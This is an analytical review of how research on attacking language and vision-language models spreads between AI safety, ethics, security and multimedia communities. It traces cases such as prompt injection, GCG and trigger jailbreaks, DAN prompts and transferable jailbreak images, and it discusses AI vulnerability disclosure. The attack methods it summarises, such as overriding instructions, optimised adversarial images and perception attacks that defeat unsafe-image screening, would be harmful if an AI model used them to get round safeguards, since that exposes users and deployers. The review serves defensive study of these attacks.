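*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines the content of AI ethics and AI safety papers instead of their authorship. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of AIES and FAccT from 2018 onwards. The 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, so they include preprints. A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it engages with the other field's positions and one for how far it combines the two fields' concerns.

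Most papers (95.4%) scored below 3 on both scales, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call disengagement. Of the other 163 papers, 72 present the two fields' concerns side by side without discussing the tensions between them, 59 try to connect the fields, and 32 attack the other field's framing.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a refusal to engage, but their scores show only an absence of discussion. A paper about poisoned training data may have no reason to discuss disputes between safety and ethics. The 95.4% therefore includes both papers that ignored relevant work and papers that had nothing to discuss. Passing references are much more common, with 40% of the safety papers and 25% of the ethics papers mentioning the other field at least once.

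The scores also involve a good deal of judgement. When the two researchers scored a sample themselves, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the later figures are not an independent check.

None of the 59 bridging papers deals with robustness and adversarial attacks, and neither do any of the 32 confrontational papers, although about 20% of the disengaged papers do. Papers on jailbreaks, data poisoning and deepfakes nevertheless now appear at ethics conferences, so attack findings can evidently reach a second community without any discussion between the two.

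### Same conferences, different methods

Separate conferences only partly explain the divide between safety and ethics research. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 main-track papers published from 2020 to 2025 at ten venues: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, three language conferences and three ethics conferences. They identified 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. The machine-learning and language conferences published 97.1% of the safety papers and 65.8% of the ethics papers. Only 63 safety papers appeared at the ethics conferences. A safety researcher who attends NeurIPS can therefore find plenty of ethics research, while someone who attends only FAccT will see little safety research.

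The two kinds of paper rely on different evidence, as the shares below show. A paper can count in several rows.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

About a fifth of safety papers design or use attacks, but fewer than one in a hundred draw on deployed systems. Most of this literature will therefore give little help to developers who want to know whether an attack matters for a real product. Silva and Oduro worked only from titles and abstracts, so they would have missed any test on a deployed product that appeared only in the body of a paper.

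Ethics papers also cover different topics at different venues. Almost half of those at NeurIPS and ICML are about privacy, while those at FAccT and AIES are spread across governance, participation and accountability. Privacy research often overlaps with security. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, an attack and the defence against it can be classified in different fields, because methods for protecting private data count as ethics while attacks that extract training data from a language model count as safety.

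### The boundary of safety has moved

Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's on 4,317 papers that appear in both collections. The labels matched for 81.1% of the ethics papers. Silva and Oduro classed only 27.3% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as safety. They put 31.0% in a class for the reliability and explanation of narrower systems, 32.1% in general machine learning and 9.6% in ethics. The 83.1% homophily therefore describes a much broader group than alignment researchers.

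Definitions of AI safety differ on attack research, among other areas. Silva and Oduro count attacks on language models as safety but place the robustness of narrow vision models under reliability. In 2022, Toner and Acharya used an earlier citation map, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, to follow three areas they counted as safety: robustness, interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings) and reward learning (having a model learn what its objective should be). Robustness included adversarial examples and data poisoning as well as accidental failures. They described safety as "a research field (or set of research fields)".

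A paper on stickers that fool a road-sign classifier would have counted as safety research in 2022 but not under Silva and Oduro's definition. Neither definition is wrong, but a reader comparing them would think attack research had left the field, although no one had changed what they work on.

Even under the narrower definition, safety research has shifted towards attacks and defences. Interpretability fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while work on attacking, testing and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. The early years have few papers, so the starting shares are unstable. Attack research on language models is now a large part of what conferences publish as safety research, and safety researchers have more professional reason to follow it than they did in 2020.

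### Who produces the safety papers

Silva and Oduro counted 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), the first year in which safety papers outnumbered ethics papers. A separate project in 2026 classified all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 and found similar growth, from 9 safety papers in 2019 (0.3%) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), not counting NeurIPS 2026. Both teams used DeepSeek models to read titles and abstracts, so the two results might share errors.

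The 2026 project also searched the full texts for ties to a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a tie. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text could be retrieved had one, or 16%. The search missed about 10% of affiliations, by the project's own estimate. If it missed a tenth of all ties, the true number would be about 167, or 17.5%.

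Most conference papers on safety now come from people with no known connection to the organisations that specialise in it. About a quarter of the 2,328 safety papers across all years are about adversarial robustness or red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses), so outsiders probably produce most of the attack findings as well. An alignment researcher who follows only the specialist organisations and their fellows would miss most of the literature.

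This doesn't show that the specialists have become more isolated. Their own output grew thirtyfold, and someone who reads the alignment forums every day may still write a paper with no recorded tie. An affiliation or a grant is evidence of who supported the work, but only indirect evidence of what its authors read.

The wider literature is even more dispersed. The Emerging Technology Observatory counts 11,829 English-language safety articles with an American author from 2019 to 2024, about 21% of the total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles worldwide. China contributed 6,772, and its annual output grew by 365%, compared with 66% for the United States. Carnegie Mellon University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences each produced more articles than any company. Among companies, Microsoft produced 326 and the German engineering firm Robert Bosch produced 93, while neither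 OpenAI nor Anthropic was in the top ten. Article counts favour large, old institutions and leave out much of what AI laboratories publish on their own websites, but they show that many findings start outside the laboratories that build the leading models.

### One connected network, with insular company laboratories

Doctoral students mapped 200 hand-picked safety papers from 2015 to 2025 and found a field that looks much more united than the one Roytburg and Miller describe. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and more than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network. When the students grouped institutions by type, such as universities and companies, the mixing coefficient was 0.087, which is close to random mixing.

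Both results can be right because they measure different things. A network is connected if a path exists between every two members, even if almost every link stays inside a group. Suppose two groups each have 500 internal links, and ten links join the groups. Everyone could belong to one connected network, and homophily, the share of links that stay inside a group, would still be 1,000 / 1,010, or 99%.

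The groups being compared also differ. The students included only safety papers and compared types of institution, so their study couldn't measure a divide between safety and ethics researchers. University and company researchers could often work together on safety even if few of them work with ethicists. The students also chose papers that practitioners regard as canonical, using reading lists and the work of prominent researchers. Such papers tend to have well-connected authors and long author lists, which makes a connected network more likely. The students have asked readers for corrections and plan to test a larger collection.

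Their map shows the main AI companies as comparatively insular. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced more papers than any other institutions, but ranked well below elite universities on a measure of how well connected an institution's partners are. This may partly reflect how authors list their affiliations. One reader pointed out that fellowship programmes draw mentors from universities and companies, so a paper written during a fellowship may appear under a university's name.

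The links between institutions depend heavily on people with more than one affiliation. These people make up less than 10% of all authors, but more than 60% of the top quarter when authors are ranked by how often they lie on the shortest path between two others. Most of them changed jobs mid-career, often between universities and industry. Hiring may therefore be an important way for companies to gain knowledge of attacks, although the map can't show what knowledge these people brought with them.

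Researchers who collaborate mainly within their own community can still read work from outside it. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) sorted 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences by acknowledged funding. The share of industry-funded papers' citations that went to other industry-funded papers was 2 percentage points above the average for all funding types. Papers with public or non-profit funding, and papers with no declared funding, had a stronger tendency to cite papers in their own category. This comparison suggests that industry-funded work is less insular, although the paper's full title refers to its "greater insularity".

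The evidence is indirect because company employees may have no grant to acknowledge, in which case they are counted as unfunded. The data also end in 2022 and cover all of AI. They give some reason to doubt that company-backed researchers ignore outside work, but they don't show whether those researchers read attack papers.

### What reference lists show

Language-processing research draws heavily on computer science and much less on other fields. Wahle and colleagues found that 81.8% of its citations go to computer science, compared with 7.6% to linguistics and 2.6% to psychology. The share of citations going to other language-processing papers rose from 5% in 1980 to 20% in 2000 and 40% in 2020, but by 2022 it had only reached the average for the 23 fields they compared.

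Most outside influence on language processing comes from other areas of computer science, especially AI, machine learning and information retrieval. An attack finding from elsewhere in computer science should therefore have a better chance of reaching language researchers than a psychology finding about how people manipulate each other. This pattern is too coarse to show how much language researchers cite computer security, and it covers all of language processing, where most papers have nothing to do with attacks.

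*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) comes closest to measuring citation flow that includes security and vision conferences. Zhang collected 16 systematization papers on AI security and privacy from USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, and SaTML. Together, these papers cited 1,162 distinct works presenting attacks or defences. Of these, 279 (24%) came from security venues and 629 (54%) from AI venues, a category that includes vision. The rest were preprints or had appeared elsewhere.

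Security researchers who write such surveys clearly read well beyond their own conferences. But a survey is meant to cover a whole topic, so researchers writing an ordinary attack paper may read less widely. Zhang's purpose was to compare attacks with defences, and the data have no baseline for how many AI papers a security survey would normally cite. The data show that findings from AI conferences reach security surveys, but not whether security findings reach alignment researchers.

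Among the cited works, attack papers outnumber defence papers by 3.5 to 1 at USENIX Security, 3 to 1 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and 4.6 to 1 at CVPR. At the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, defence papers slightly outnumber attack papers. An alignment researcher who reads only the machine-learning conferences would therefore see a larger share of defence papers than one who also reads security and vision papers.

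*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) found the same contrast in what researchers publish. Among more than 400 papers at the six leading vision and machine-learning venues over three years, about 74% of those at machine-learning venues dealt with defences, compared with 40% at vision venues. Zhang's shares were lower, with defences making up only about 18% of the CVPR papers that the security surveys cited and about 55% of the NeurIPS papers. This could mean that security researchers take up attacks from other fields more readily than defences, but the evidence is weak because the periods and topics differ.

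Some attack research is scattered across many venues. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed attacks on models that work with tables of data, such as records of network traffic, and found 53 publications in 46 venues. A study limited to a dozen conferences would miss most of these publications, as would a researcher who follows only those conferences.

### The venues that the studies leave out

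The studies of safety and ethics leave out most of the venues where attack research appears.

| Study | Material | Coverage of vision, multimedia and the four main security conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 papers from 12 venues | None |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 papers from 10 venues | None |
| Classification of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 55,794 papers | None |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 3,555 papers | No complete proceedings; single papers may enter through the safety collection |
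| Map of canonical safety papers | 200 papers | Single papers only, if the students chose them |
| Gnewuch and colleagues | 49,811 papers from 10 venues | CVPR and ICCV; no multimedia or security conference |
| Zhang | 1,162 works cited by 16 surveys | Vision and all four security conferences, as cited works; no separate figure for multimedia |

SaTML is the closest thing to a security conference in Roytburg and Miller's collection, and it supplied only 112 of their papers. They also used a language model to filter the collection and told it to reject papers about protecting systems from traditional cybersecurity threats. Excluding those papers made sense for comparing safety with ethics, but it also removed some of the people who might link safety to security.

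None of these studies measures how often alignment papers cite papers from security, vision or multimedia conferences, or how often alignment researchers co-author papers with people from those fields. Any claim that multimedia researchers' attacks don't reach alignment researchers therefore rests on individual cases and on inference from other pairs of fields.

The 83.1% figure for safety and ethics researchers doesn't show whether alignment researchers are more or less separate from multimedia and security researchers. Safety and ethics researchers share several large conferences, while alignment and multimedia researchers mostly do not, which suggests a wider gap. But alignment and security researchers often test the same language models with the same kinds of attack, and they disagree less about what counts as evidence than safety and ethics researchers do.

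## Which attack findings have reached alignment researchers, and how?

The best available evidence of which attacks alignment researchers have taken up comes from tracing individual findings from one author to the next, because the network studies don't show this. The six cases below come from language processing, computer vision, multimedia, computer security, and the blogs on which prompt injection first spread. An author counts here as alignment-focused if they work for or receive funding from an organisation that specialises in the safety of advanced AI, or if they presented the work at a safety workshop. Alignment researchers may have taken up some findings earlier than these examples show, so the true lags could be shorter.

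### Prompt injection spread through blogs first

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which a user's text overrode the instructions in a translation prompt for OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He compared it to SQL injection and called it a security exploit, because developers were already building products by combining their own instructions with text from strangers. Readers could try Goodside's example on OpenAI's website.

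Many people did something similar within days. The AI Incident Database's *GPT-3-Based Twitter Bot Hijacked Using Prompt Injection Attacks* records that on 15 September, Twitter users made a recruitment company's bot repeat whatever they liked. By 16 September, Ars Technica had published an article about it, which Willison (2022) linked to. The security expert Bruce Schneier discussed the attack on his blog the same month.

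The earliest uptake found at a safety venue is a study of the attack that Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro presented at the ML Safety Workshop of NeurIPS 2022, about three months after Goodside's tweet. In December, the security firm NCC Group published an explanation of the attack, *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022). Later papers continued to cite the blogs. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) lists Willison's post and NCC Group's article alongside the workshop paper. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still cites Willison's post as the source for prompt injection, almost four years after it appeared.

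OpenAI published a response in April 2024, 19 months after the tweet. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue that models are vulnerable because they give the same priority to instructions from developers, users and web pages. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank these sources and to ignore instructions that conflict with those from a higher-ranked source. They had other models write attacks for the training data, then taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if it had never seen the attacks. Protection against attempts to extract a developer's hidden instructions improved by 63%. Robustness to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained none. The model also refused some harmless requests.

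Their paper cites Willison's post and the workshop paper as sources on the attack. In July 2024, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o mini used the method. Prompt injection therefore reached the fourth level of uptake, change. The link between the findings and the change is unusually clear because OpenAI's researchers explained why they developed the defence.

According to Willison's *15 posts tagged "jailbreaking"* (2026), Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported tests on about 600 prompt-injection scenarios. With safeguards, the model resisted 89% of the attacks in a computer-use test. In June 2026, Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and the alignment researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported that models judge who wrote a piece of text more by its style than by the tags that mark its source. Rewriting the attack text in a different style cut the attacks' average success rate from 61% to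 10%. They also published a blog version of their paper, a practice Willison thinks can greatly increase a paper's impact.

### The same attack, reported privately

Preamble, an AI security company, found the attack before Goodside did. Its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) describes how the company reported the attack to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. By the company's account, OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble kept the report private for 142 days, until 22 September, when the attack was already in the news. Jon Cefalu of Preamble announced the release in a comment on Schneier's blog, under the post *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022).

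No outside researcher could cite or build on the report during those months, and what OpenAI did with it internally is unknown. Both discoveries concerned the same weakness in the same company's models, which suggests that publicity explains much of the difference in how far they spread. Preamble's researchers also posted a preprint in early September 2022, days before the tweet. Its title uses the established term "handcrafted adversarial examples", which barely describes what was new. Willison linked to the preprint, but other people adopted the name in the blog post.

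### Trigger phrases and automated jailbreaks

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched automatically for short sequences of words or word fragments that cause a model to fail when added to any input. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a trigger cut a model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. Other triggers made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produce racist text. The researchers needed full access to one model to find a trigger, but the triggers also worked on other models. They published the work as a preprint in August 2019 and presented it at EMNLP.

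In 2020 an overlapping team used a similar search in AutoPrompt, a method for finding prompts that elicit knowledge from a model. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues built on AutoPrompt to search for text that jailbreaks chat models. Their attack, GCG, was optimised on open models but also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard. Two of the GCG researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, so the trigger research took about 47 months to reach alignment-focused authors who used it.

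Much of that time probably passed because researchers would have had few models to use a method for overcoming refusals on. In 2019, few people had access to a model trained to refuse harmful requests, and this remained so until ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

GCG spread much faster. In September 2023, just over a month after GCG appeared, Luke Bailey, Euan Ong, Stuart Russell and Scott Emmons, several of them from an alignment research group at Berkeley, posted a preprint on images that control a model's behaviour. Inspired by Zou's result, they tried to make such images work across models, though they may have added that experiment in a later revision. Other alignment-focused researchers have since used GCG or AdvBench, the set of harmful requests that Zou's team released with it.

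The trigger research also reached OpenAI through its first author, Eric Wallace, who worked at the Allen Institute for AI in 2019 and was joint first author of OpenAI's instruction hierarchy paper in 2024. That paper cites the trigger research as a precedent for automated red-teaming, which the OpenAI team used to generate attacks hidden in search results. Because Wallace was citing his own work, the citation is weak evidence that his colleagues had read it, but he clearly brought the knowledge with him. This fits the earlier evidence that people who change jobs carry findings between institutions.

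It is less clear how far developers have dealt with GCG. In June 2026, Willison wondered whether Anthropic had ever successfully addressed this class of attack, and suggested that its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen inputs and outputs, were relevant.

### Jailbreak prompts from online communities

Xinyue Shen and other security researchers collected jailbreak prompts that people were sharing on sites such as Reddit and Discord, and tested them on language models. They posted the study as a preprint in August 2023 and presented it at ACM CCS in October 2024. Its title begins with "Do Anything Now", the phrase that the well-known DAN jailbreaks are named after.

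*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) cited the study in July 2024, 11 months after the study's preprint and three months before the conference. The team included Anthropic employees and received funding from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. The paper cites the study only to support a general statement that people have attacked language models with text, so this is uptake at the first level, citation. The study is well known among jailbreak researchers, and a fuller search might find alignment researchers who used its data.

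OpenAI's instruction hierarchy paper shows how hard it is to trace a finding of this kind. It uses a DAN prompt as an example of a request that the model should learn to refuse. DAN was already widespread online, so OpenAI's researchers didn't need an academic paper to learn about it. They cite a "Shen et al., 2024" for work on AI agents, but this is apparently a different Shen. A program that matched citations by name and year could mistake this for uptake of the CCS study.

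### Can a jailbreak image work on more than one model?

Vision-language models take pictures and text as input and reply in text. In a June 2023 preprint, Carlini and colleagues showed that altered images could make such models produce toxic text. Bailey's team studied similar attacks about two months later. These attacks relied on full access to the model's internal values, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. The threat to commercial products therefore depends largely on whether the attacks transfer, meaning that an image designed against an open model also works on a model the attacker cannot inspect.

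The early evidence conflicted. Schaeffer and colleagues compared 18 earlier papers on attacks with images. They recorded successful transfer in four, partial or mixed results in two, and failure in four. For the other eight, they found no clear statement either way. They called the research "patchwork" for several reasons:

- Most papers tested a few models, often built on older language models without safety training.
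- Researchers used different attacks and datasets, and some descriptions of methods didn't match the published code.
- Many studies measured only toxic language, and not whether a reply would help someone do harm.
- Some reported no success rate without the attack, or didn't explain what counted as success.

The results conflict partly because the attacks had different aims. Two of the four papers with successful transfer tested attacks meant to make models misdescribe a picture or produce a chosen output, rather than jailbreaks.

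#### The 2024 experiment

Schaeffer and colleagues tested more than 40 open models, including 18 they built and released themselves. They adjusted each image using gradients, which show how small changes to an image affect a model's output, until the attacked models became likely to give harmful answers to a set of requests. They then tried each image on other models with requests it had not been optimised on. Claude 3 Opus judged whether the replies were both harmful and useful to someone with harmful aims.

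The images always jailbroke the model they were optimised against, usually within 500 steps, but had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision component or the same language model. Optimising an image against eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one. The resulting image jailbroke all eight but failed on other models.

The attack images transferred only between very similar models. When two models started from identical components and one received extra training data, an image designed for one model raised the other's score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the model it was designed for was about 87.5%. An image designed for a model early in its training lost most of its effect on later versions of that model. Attacking eight models closely related to a target usually produced near-maximum scores on the target, but not when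 the target had gone through a different sequence of training stages.

These results contradicted those of Zhenxing Niu and colleagues, who had reported earlier in 2024 that their jailbreak images transferred to four other open models. Schaeffer's team weren't sure why, but suggested several explanations. Niu's team counted a reply as a success if it didn't begin with a standard refusal, so a nonsensical reply could count. They also didn't report how often the models complied without the image. When Schaeffer's team gave one of these models a request from Niu's paper without an image, it produced a nearly identical harmful reply.

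Schaeffer's team didn't claim that transfer was impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks and said a different method might have produced different results.

#### Why images and text behaved differently

Javier Rando and colleagues independently failed to transfer image jailbreaks between models in 2024, although GCG's text jailbreaks did transfer. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that attacks transfer when they change the data that models share, but not when they change a model's own internal representation of that data.

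Their mathematical argument starts with a simple model, *f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*), where φ turns the input *x* into a list of numbers and *w* converts that list into the answer. For any invertible matrix *Q*, replacing φ(*x*) with *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and *w* with *Q*ᵀ*w* produces a second model that gives exactly the same answers but can have different internal numbers. A change to the input therefore affects both models' answers equally. But adding the same change δ directly to the internal numbers shifts the first model's answer by *w* · δ and the second's by *w* · (*Q*δ), which is usually different.

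If *Q* is a random rotation or reflection, the best attack on the first model pushes the second in the intended direction only half the time. The average size of its effect on the second model is about √(2/(π*H*)) times its effect on the first, where *H* is the number of internal dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the effect is about 1.2% as large.

Many vision-language models use an adapter to translate a picture into a language model's internal representation. Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture therefore acts more like a change to the model's internal numbers than like ordinary data, and that each model's adapter translates pictures differently. Text attacks designed against two such models worked on some of 14 others, with success rates from 0% to 100%. Attacks also transferred when the researchers bypassed the adapter and optimised an image's representation directly.

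This explanation for the 2024 result is plausible, and two of the researchers who proposed it had worked on that experiment. However, real models differ by more than a rotation, and the team didn't test models that process images and text together from the first layer. *FORCE* (2025), a separate study, also attributes poor transfer to features specific to the attacked model and proposes a way to make attacks rely on them less.

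#### What the 2026 attacks achieved

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the negative result and reports an attack, UltraBreak, that overcomes part of the problem. The researchers designed a single image against one open model and tested it on others. They also retested a jailbreak from ACM Multimedia 2024. The table shows average success rates on models that neither attack was designed against.

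| Test | No attack | ACM Multimedia attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench, five open models | 40.6% | 20.0% | 71.1% |
| AdvBench, five open models | 6.0% | 5.2% | 52.2% |
| MM-SafetyBench, five open models | 35.1% | 21.8% | 58.5% |
| Mixed requests, three commercial models | 20.0% | 14.6% | 32.3% |

Cui and colleagues included the baseline that Schaeffer's team had found missing elsewhere. The attack raised the success rate on the commercial models by only 12 percentage points over that baseline. These were small models (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku), and the researchers left out the most harmful requests.

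UltraBreak also adds text to the request, which accounts for some of its success. On four of the open models, the average AdvBench success rate was about 6% without an attack, 26% with the added text alone and 58% with the image as well. Nearly all of the gain from text came from one weakly protected model. On SafeBench, the text alone did not change the average, so the attack needed the image there.

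Attacks that change what a model sees transfer much better. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures slightly so that models would describe a different scene. In September 2026 they reported an average success rate of 77.1% on ten leading commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. They counted an attack as successful if a judge model rated the similarity between the resulting description and the description of the intended scene above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

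This attack can defeat a safety measure by making the model misjudge a picture. It isn't a jailbreak, since the model may still follow its rules perfectly. When Nie and colleagues asked models to identify unsafe images, the attack cut GPT-5.5's detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%. More reasoning didn't reliably help.

The 2024 result therefore still holds for the simple method that Schaeffer's team tested, but it does not mean that commercial models are safe from images designed on open ones. This research has not shown that a universal jailbreak image transfers to the strongest current models, while transfer of a false scene is well established. The 2026 papers are too recent for a lack of uptake by alignment researchers to mean much.

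### A multimedia attack with little visible uptake

The ACM Multimedia attack in the table comes from *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models*, which Ruofan Wang and colleagues posted in May 2024 and presented at the conference that autumn. It combines an altered image with added text. When Cui and colleagues repeated it on SafeBench, it succeeded on 97.8% of requests to the model it was designed for, but on other models it usually did worse than no attack at all. The poor results on other models don't contradict the original claim, because the title describes only a "white-box" attack, which needs full access to the model.

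No evidence turned up that alignment-focused authors have used the attack. Schaeffer's paper doesn't cite it among its 115 references, although the attack preprint had appeared about two months earlier. Cui's team did use the attack in an experiment, but one member, Xingjun Ma, had also worked on the original. Nie and colleagues cite the attack paper too. Researchers who study images do read multimedia papers. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, lists at least four attack papers from ACM Multimedia.

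Alignment researchers may have had good reason not to take up this attack. They could already cite several 2023 papers to show that full access to a model makes image jailbreaks possible. This attack was stronger on its target but didn't help with transfer, which was the open problem.

Audio attacks could well be another gap. Mao and colleagues only briefly mention jailbreaks that use simulated emotion in speech, and their survey mostly covers text and images.

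### How the cases compare

The table gives the earliest uptake found among alignment-focused authors. The last column includes uptake by anyone, including developers.

| Finding | First appearance and venue | Earliest alignment-focused uptake found | Lag | Highest level found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal trigger phrases | August 2019, preprint; then EMNLP | July 2023, GCG, by way of AutoPrompt | 47 months | Use |
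| GCG automated jailbreaks | July 2023, preprint | September 2023, Bailey's team | About 1 month, or longer if added in a revision | Use |
| Jailbreak images | June 2023, preprint; then NeurIPS | September 2023, Bailey's team | About 2 months | Use |
| Jailbreak prompts from online communities | August 2023, preprint; CCS in October 2024 | July 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues | 11 months from the preprint | Citation |
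| White-box multimodal jailbreak | May 2024, preprint; then ACM Multimedia | None found | None | Use, by a team with a shared author |
| Prompt injection, made public | September 2022, Twitter and a blog | December 2022, NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop | About 3 months | Change |
| Prompt injection, reported privately | May 2022, report to OpenAI | None found while private | None | Receipt confirmed; no uptake visible |

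The conference date mattered little in these cases. Alignment-focused authors took up the GCG and jailbreak-image attacks while the papers were still preprints, cited the CCS study before the conference, and learned of prompt injection without any conference paper. An early preprint seems to help, but it isn't enough, since the ACM Multimedia attack had one too.

Relevance to deployed systems fits the pattern better. Prompt injection affected products that people were already using, and GCG worked on the best-known chatbots of 2023. The multimedia attack worked mainly on the open model it was designed for. But the CCS study examined prompts that real users were sharing, and the only uptake found in alignment-focused work was a passing citation. Perhaps alignment researchers could find similar prompts online without using the study's collection.

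Access to models made it easier for others to continue the work. Anyone with a GPT-3 account could try prompt injection. Schaeffer's team and Gupta's team both relied on Prismatic, a public collection of vision-language models that vary in known ways. Without it, they could not have tested which shared components affect transfer.

Released data and code also helped findings spread. Bailey's, Niu's, Schaeffer's, Gupta's and Cui's teams all used AdvBench, which made their results easier to compare, although they scored success differently. Cui's team could also rerun the multimedia attack, so a lack of reproducible methods doesn't explain the attack's limited uptake.

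Some of these findings may have drawn readers because their authors were well known. Carlini worked on both GCG and the early image attacks, and Willison already had an audience among programmers. The trigger paper reached OpenAI because its first author went to work there.

Six findings are too few to establish which of the factors caused a finding to spread, especially since the likely causes often occur together. GCG, for example, had prominent authors, an early preprint, reusable data and successful attacks on commercial products, so it is unclear how much each contributed to its spread.

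The selection is also biased towards findings that somebody noticed. Preamble's report is known because the company published it after another person had made the attack famous. Companies may have received other reports that nobody has published, and many conference papers may describe attacks that no later author mentions. A comparison of well-known cases could therefore exaggerate how often and how quickly findings reach alignment researchers.

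## Do developers act on the vulnerabilities reported to them?

Companies seldom publish what they do with reports of AI vulnerabilities. When Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI in 2022, OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, but outsiders could not see what it did next. The available evidence comes from companies' rules for people who report flaws, surveys of practitioners, and the few cases that became public.

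### The usual route from researcher to company

Computer security has a well-established procedure for telling a company about a flaw.

1. **Finding the rules.** The researcher looks for the company's vulnerability disclosure policy, its published rules for reporting flaws. A good policy gives a contact, lists which products and kinds of flaw are in scope, and sets limits on testing. It may include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.
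2. **Reporting.** The researcher privately sends a description and usually a demonstration. If the company runs a bug bounty, it pays for valid reports.
3. **Triage.** Employees try to reproduce the flaw, decide whether it is in scope, and rate its severity.
4. **Fixing.** Engineers change the product and check that the demonstration no longer works.
5. **Publication.** The researcher publishes the details after the fix, or after an agreed deadline.

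Flaws in AI models complicate several of these steps. Triage depends on reproducing the flaw, but a model can answer the same request differently each time. If a jailbreak works in 30% of attempts, an employee who tries it five times has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of seeing it fail every time and wrongly dismissing the report.

Checking a fix takes far more attempts. To be 95% confident that the success rate has fallen below 1%, the employee would need to see the attack fail about 300 times in a row, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Even that result would apply only to the wording tested, and a small change might make the attack work again.

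The procedure also assumes that one company can fix the flaw, but many products run on a model that another company trained. A researcher who jailbreaks a shop's chatbot may not know whose model it uses, and the shop can't retrain the model. Some attacks, such as GCG, work on models from several companies at once.

Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson received a weak response from companies to their attack on language-processing systems. In *Talking Trojan* (2022), they compare it with the response to a similar attack on source code. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes several remedies: a standard form for AI flaw reports, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection, and shared infrastructure that would pass a report to every company the flaw may affect. However, each additional recipient could leak the flaw before anyone has fixed it.

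### What 264 companies accept

The most detailed evidence on AI disclosure policies comes from a 2025 analysis of 264 AI vendors, including developers of large models and makers of chatbots and data-science software. The researchers read each vendor's current policy and traced earlier versions back to 2018.

Of the vendors studied, 36% had no reporting channel, not even an email address for security problems. Another 8% offered only an address or similar contact, 16% had a formal policy but did not pay for reports, and 40% ran a bug bounty. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that train models, 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no channel. Among vendors of data-science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no channel, although outsiders may find those products harder to reach.

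The table shows how many policies explicitly accept or exclude some of the main kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Accept | Exclude | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
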